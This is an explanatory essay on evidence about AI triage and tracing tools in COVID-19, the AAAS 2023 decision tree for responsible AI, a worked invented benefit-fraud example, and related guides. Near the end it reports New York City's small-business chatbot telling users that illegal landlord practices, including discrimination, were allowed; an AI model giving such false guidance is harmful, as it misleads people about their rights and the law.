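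The people with the most reason to withhold their data may be the ones an algorithm treats worst if they are missing from it. Taking their data without asking would make the algorithm more accurate but deepen their mistrust. Harrus and Wyndham called for a "careful balancing act", which is sensible but doesn't settle what a hospital should do when patients refuse.

In opinion polls, Newman and colleagues found that most Americans, regardless of gender or race, hesitated to give AI real decision-making power in health care and had very little trust in companies using their health data. But the polls seldom included enough people from minority groups to compare their views, and seldom included questions about unequal treatment. So they can't show how much mistrust there is in a particular community or what would reduce it.

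The report's main recommendation on triage is to create independent software auditors who would check that an algorithm is both technically valid and ethical, so that an unfair tool couldn't be approved on technical grounds alone. Harrus and Wyndham also wanted developers to assess how strong the evidence is that an algorithm identifies the patients most affected by the disease. Auditors would need access to a company's data and the power to keep a bad product out of hospitals, and companies would be unlikely to agree to that unless hospitals or the law required it.

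### Evidence on AI in hospitals

Research on AI in hospitals supports the call for auditors. *Artificial Intelligence Applications for COVID-19 in Intensive Care and Emergency Settings* reviews studies published up to October 2020 and finds a high risk of bias in all 11 predictive models it assesses. Bias here means flawed methods, such as using too few patients or handling missing data badly, not necessarily prejudice against a group. However, most models of this kind never reached patients, so the review doesn't show what hospitals were using.

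In *Artificial intelligence applications used in the clinical response to COVID-19*, Mann, Berdahl and colleagues (2022) at RAND, an American research organization, identified 66 tools that reached patients. They found no public evidence for 24 of them, including six of the nine that monitored patients for signs of getting worse. Doctors often use such monitoring tools to decide when a very sick patient needs more care.

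Evaluation results differed greatly depending on who did the testing. People connected to the developers wrote 60 of the 90 evaluations that Mann and colleagues examined, and 59 of these supported using the tool. Of the 30 independent evaluations, 14 were favorable, seven were neutral and nine were against. Independent researchers may have picked the more doubtful tools to test, which would explain part of the gap. Even so, a hospital that read only the developers' studies would have had almost no warning of a bad tool.

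*Artificial Intelligence in the COVID-19 Response*, a broader report by Mann, Berdahl and colleagues from the same project, adds 54 tools used in public health, including cameras that monitored health-related behavior and chatbots that answered questions. The researchers found supporting studies for only eight of these tools.

Algorithms influenced who got scarce care. One helped to decide every allocation of donor lungs in the United States, and another estimated the risk of severe disease for patients across Britain's National Health Service. In one case, health workers used a tool that measured health disparities by area when deciding which patients should get remdesivir, an antiviral drug in short supply. A triage algorithm can therefore be designed to take disadvantage into account.

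Mann and colleagues also describe AI's importance as more mixed than Wyndham's mention of a clear demand for it might suggest. A few tools served hundreds of thousands of patients, but they found no major surge in hospitals' use of AI, and more than half of the tools either existed before the pandemic or were adapted from earlier ones. Harrus and Wyndham wrote partly about what triage algorithms might do in a future crisis.

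### The people missing from the evidence

The COVID-19 report mainly surveys published work, so it has the same gaps as that work. The most serious gap concerns marginalized people, to whom the report was supposed to pay particular attention. Harrus and Wyndham acknowledged that the experiences of those affected by these technologies were "inadequately documented", and they asked others to fill the gap. Their warnings about unequal harm are well reasoned, but they rest more on how the technology works and on past abuses than on what happened to people in 2020. *Bias in algorithms of AI systems developed for COVID-19* (Delgado, de Manuel and colleagues, 2022) examined the same two uses for bias, also using the academic literature.

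Good Morning America's later *Contact tracing with smartphones* mentions research suggesting that tracing apps might not help people who don't speak English. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* in November 2026. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the inquiry found that the apps were hard to use for some people, particularly those with little access to digital technology, and that people told to isolate got too little money and practical help. A more accurate app would not have solved the lack of support, since someone who can't afford to miss work may ignore even a correct warning.

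Much less is known about triage. Mann and colleagues found no randomized trials of any of the 66 tools. They found only one study of a tool's effect on patients' health, and it compared death rates before and after the tool was introduced. Because so little is known about the tools' effects on patients in general, no one can tell whether they left marginalized patients better or worse off.

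## The 2023 decision tree for organizations considering AI

In August 2023 AAAS published the Decision Tree for the Responsible Application of Artificial Intelligence, a series of questions to help an organization decide whether to develop or deploy an AI tool. In *Position*, a machine learning conference paper, Hartman, Ong and colleagues (2025) credit the decision tree to the program and recommend it alongside their own approach to AI research. They like that it prompts people to consider whether AI is the right solution before they start work. They also distinguish it from a checklist, because the organization is supposed to keep returning to the questions.

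### The four steps

Harsha Srivatsa, a product manager, gives a brief, second-hand summary of the tree in *A Decision Tree for Responsible AI Implementation*, an undated LinkedIn article. Srivatsa doesn't explain what should follow a bad answer, but the order of the steps suggests it.

| Step | What the organization considers | Likely consequence of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions | What the problem is, who has a stake in it, and whether AI suits it | Define the problem better, or solve it without AI |
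| Data | Whether the training data fits the purpose, represents the people concerned and was ethically handled | Find better data, or stop |
| Tool | How the developers built and tested the model, and whether it is reliable in the intended setting | Test it further, or choose another tool |
| Deployment | What risks and effects the tool would have in use | Change how people would use it, or don't deploy it |

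*Having ChatGPT analyze the Decision Tree*, a Pascal's Chatbot Q&As blog post of ChatGPT's comments on the document, adds some details, but it is weaker evidence because chatbots make mistakes and this one worked from extracts. According to ChatGPT, AAAS wants limits to be proportionate and temporary, with oversight in which the people concerned have a say. ChatGPT describes these as limits on AI systems, but AAAS more likely meant limits that an AI tool places on people's rights, because the wording closely follows the human rights test of proportionality. Srivatsa's expanded version of the tree also includes a question about limits on fundamental rights.

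ChatGPT also mentions a list of traits that often go with unequal harm, including race, disability, location and immigration status. An organization can use the list to check a tool's results separately for each group. After deployment, the organization should monitor and audit the tool regularly.

### An invented example: flagging benefit fraud

Suppose a city office pays rent assistance to 20,000 households, and a vendor offers it a model that flags claims likely to be fraudulent. The office would suspend payment on each flagged claim until an investigator checked it. The office and all the figures are invented.

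The office starts by examining the problem. It audits 1,000 random claims and finds 20 frauds, which suggests about 400 among all its claims. Ten are duplicates, in which one household claims twice, and a simple program that compares names and bank accounts would catch them. In the other ten, the claimant hid some income. The office also talks to claimants, landlords and caseworkers, and learns that a household can face eviction after missing a single month's rent. It decides to match records to find the duplicates and to consider AI only for hidden income.

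Next, the office looks at the data. The model would learn from the office's past investigations, but most of those began with tips from neighbors in two districts. The records therefore reflect where the office looked for fraud, and a model trained on them would tend to flag people in those districts. The random audit doesn't have this flaw, but its ten cases of hidden income are far too few to train a model. The office could reasonably stop here, but the vendor says it has corrected the bias, so the office agrees to test the tool.

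The vendor advertises 95% accuracy, but only about 1% of the remaining claims are fraudulent, so a program that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate. The office runs the model on the 990 audited claims that are not duplicates. It flags 55 of them, six correctly and 49 wrongly. Among honest claimants, it flags 28 of the 200 in the two districts (14%) and 21 of the 780 elsewhere (under 3%).

Finally, the office considers deployment. If the same rates held for all its claims, the model would catch about 120 frauds, and the office would suspend payments to about 980 honest households, 560 of them in the two districts. Protecting public money is a legitimate aim, but suspending payments is unnecessary, because the office could keep paying while an investigator checks. Even then, honest people in the two districts would be about five times as likely as others to come under suspicion.

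The office rejects the model and matches records instead, which should catch about 200 duplicates with little risk to honest claimants. If the test had gone better, the office might have tried the model for a year without suspending payments. It would then have needed to publish error rates by district and decide in advance how large a gap between districts would end the trial.

During the pandemic, California's employment department bought an AI system to detect fraudulent benefit claims. It led to 1.1 million claims being invalidated, more than half of them legitimate, according to *To AI or Not to AI* (Srinivasan and Laird, 2025), a guide for public agencies from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit.

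TechTonic Justice's *Decision Guide for Considering AI Use* rejects any use of AI to accuse low-income people of fraud, which it lists among the uses that have "failed repeatedly with devastating consequences". An office following this advice would have sent the vendor away at once. A flat rule is safer when someone could lose their home over a mistake, but it would exclude even a tool that made fewer false accusations than the investigators do.

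### Two later guides

Of two later guides, Srinivasan and Laird's more closely resembles the AAAS tree. Under their guide, an agency first identifies its most pressing problems and lists possible solutions, including ones that use no technology. It then evaluates AI, compares it with the alternatives, and explains its decision to the public. For fraud, the alternatives include simple rules that catch odd claims, better security, and educating people to prevent fraud.

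As with the tree, the agency looks at the problem before the technology, checks the data, and may conclude that it shouldn't use AI. Srinivasan and Laird add more detail on what should stop a project. Their warning signs include having nobody at the agency who can question a vendor's claims, and relying on a risky stand-in for missing information, such as using a family's contact with public services to measure its stability. They also treat approval as "yes, for now" and warn agencies not to keep a bad system just because they have already paid for it.

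The decision tree lists fraud detection among the uses of AI with some evidence of success, but it also warns that AI tends to be bad at predicting how people will behave. These two points may be consistent, depending on what the model looks for. A model can find a forged document or an odd billing pattern in the claim itself, whereas judging which claimants are likely to cheat means predicting behavior.

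The other guide is for human rights assessments, structured studies of whose rights a product or policy may affect, how badly, and what to do about it. The National Academies' *How to Conduct a Human Rights Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a session at an engineering symposium where Betsy Popken of the University of California, Berkeley, and Lindsey Andersen of BSR, an organization that advises companies on responsible business, taught the method.

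The assessors start with a long list of rights and pick out those the product could affect. They rate each risk by its scope (how many people it could affect), its scale (how serious the harm would be) and its remediability (whether a remedy could restore people to their situation before the harm). They then rank the risks by severity and likelihood, and decide how to respond to each based on how closely their organization is connected to the harm and how much influence it has.

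In the invented example, the scope is fairly small because the office would wrongly suspend payments to about 5% of households. But the scale is very serious if some of those households are evicted, and back payments wouldn't get their homes back. An office that only counted errors would miss how severe and lasting the harm could be.

At the symposium, participants practiced on the case of a media company that wanted to buy a custom language model for its journalists, one of whom would use it to report on COVID-19. Several groups saw false health information as a serious risk, but they disagreed about whether the harm could be remedied. One participant said these differences made it hard to produce a balanced evaluation. The ratings depend a good deal on who gives them, which is a reason to include both people who know the technology and people it may harm.

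Popken acknowledged that the method is more qualitative than quantitative and isn't a technical assessment. The method would show the city office how badly a false accusation could hurt someone, but not how often the model produces one. The AAAS tree covers both questions, though it apparently covers human rights in less depth.

A human rights assessment by BSR had a documented effect on a Google tool for recognizing celebrities in pictures and video. BSR assessed the tool while Google was developing it, and Google then restricted it to professionally filmed media, screened customers and let celebrities opt out of the database. Andersen said these steps significantly lowered the risks, although she was describing her own organization's work.

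### Why use human rights standards?

*Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) argues that human rights are a better guide to AI harms than a list an organization writes itself, because courts and UN bodies have spent decades working out what those rights mean. Human rights are also broad enough to cover harms that people often treat separately. For example, a threat to public health is also a threat to the right to health.

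They recommend the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) for companies, which the human rights treaties don't bind directly. The principles set out what companies should do to respect human rights, and they include the three ratings used at the symposium. A hospital or bank that buys AI may already know these principles and could then discuss risks with the developer in terms they both understand.

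Allison-Hope and colleagues base their advice on long experience and don't compare the results of different methods. Most of them worked at Google, which would benefit from the reduction in overlapping regulations they hope for. Still, their argument for a common vocabulary is good. They note that the main US government framework for managing AI risk, published in 2023, didn't refer to the Guiding Principles, and that the State Department tried to connect risk management with human rights in 2024. If Srivatsa's summary is right, AAAS had already drawn on both that framework and human rights in its decision tree.

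### The tree is voluntary

The tree is voluntary, and an office that has already decided to buy a system can answer every question in a way that supports the purchase. There is no public sign that any organization has used the tree to make a decision. Hartman and colleagues cite it, and Srivatsa adapts it, but neither describes an organization using it. Some may have used it privately, especially if they decided against AI and had nothing to announce. But the tree probably wasn't well known, because 19 months after AAAS published it, Srinivasan and Laird still saw "a dearth of guidance" on whether to use AI.

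One reply is that governments can make the same questions compulsory. Virginia already requires state agencies to determine that AI is the best of several options before they use it, and to analyze the costs and benefits of the alternatives. Allison-Hope and colleagues add that voluntary standards are easier to update than laws, and point out that the European Union drafted its AI Act before generative AI became prominent.

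This reply is only partly convincing. A law can require an agency to compare options, but the agency can do that carelessly too. The tree is especially hard to enforce if it is meant as a continuing conversation, which is harder to inspect than a form. Independent auditors, whom Harrus and Wyndham wanted for triage algorithms, would help. A cheaper measure is for agencies to publish their reasons, as Srinivasan and Laird recommend, so that the people affected can challenge them.

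### General-purpose models

The tree's second step is hard for an organization that buys a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind popular chatbots. The buyer usually can't inspect the training data, so it can't tell whom the data represents or how the developer got it. At the symposium, one group proposed training the journalists' model only on peer-reviewed research and information from medical experts, which might work for a custom model but isn't an option for an organization buying a finished one.

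Srinivasan and Laird advise agencies to treat a vendor's failure to answer their questions as a warning sign, even if the vendor says the answer is a trade secret. Applied strictly, this advice would rule out many general-purpose models. It makes sense for a tool that decides who gets benefits but seems excessive for one that helps staff reformat documents.

A more practical reply is for the buyer to test what it can see. Allison-Hope and colleagues point out that a developer knows more about how a system was trained, while the organization using it knows more about its inputs and outputs. If the city office wanted a chatbot to explain its rules, for example, it could collect 300 real questions from claimants, in all the languages they use, and have caseworkers check the chatbot's answers. It would need to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model.

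New York City's chatbot for small businesses, released in October 2023, shows why such tests matter. It sometimes told users that illegal practices by landlords, including discrimination, were allowed. Testing it with questions about housing law would probably have exposed the problem before the release. The city could also have used the model only to match each question to an answer that staff had written, one of the designs that Srinivasan and Laird describe. That would have prevented the chatbot from making up laws, though it might still have chosen the wrong answer.

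Testing replaces only part of the second step. It can show that a model works badly for speakers of one language, but not whether the developer collected the data ethically. It can also miss rare errors. Hartman and colleagues warn that when many applications use the same few models, they all inherit those models' defects. One buyer's tests won't reveal all of these problems, so buyers would learn more if they shared their results.
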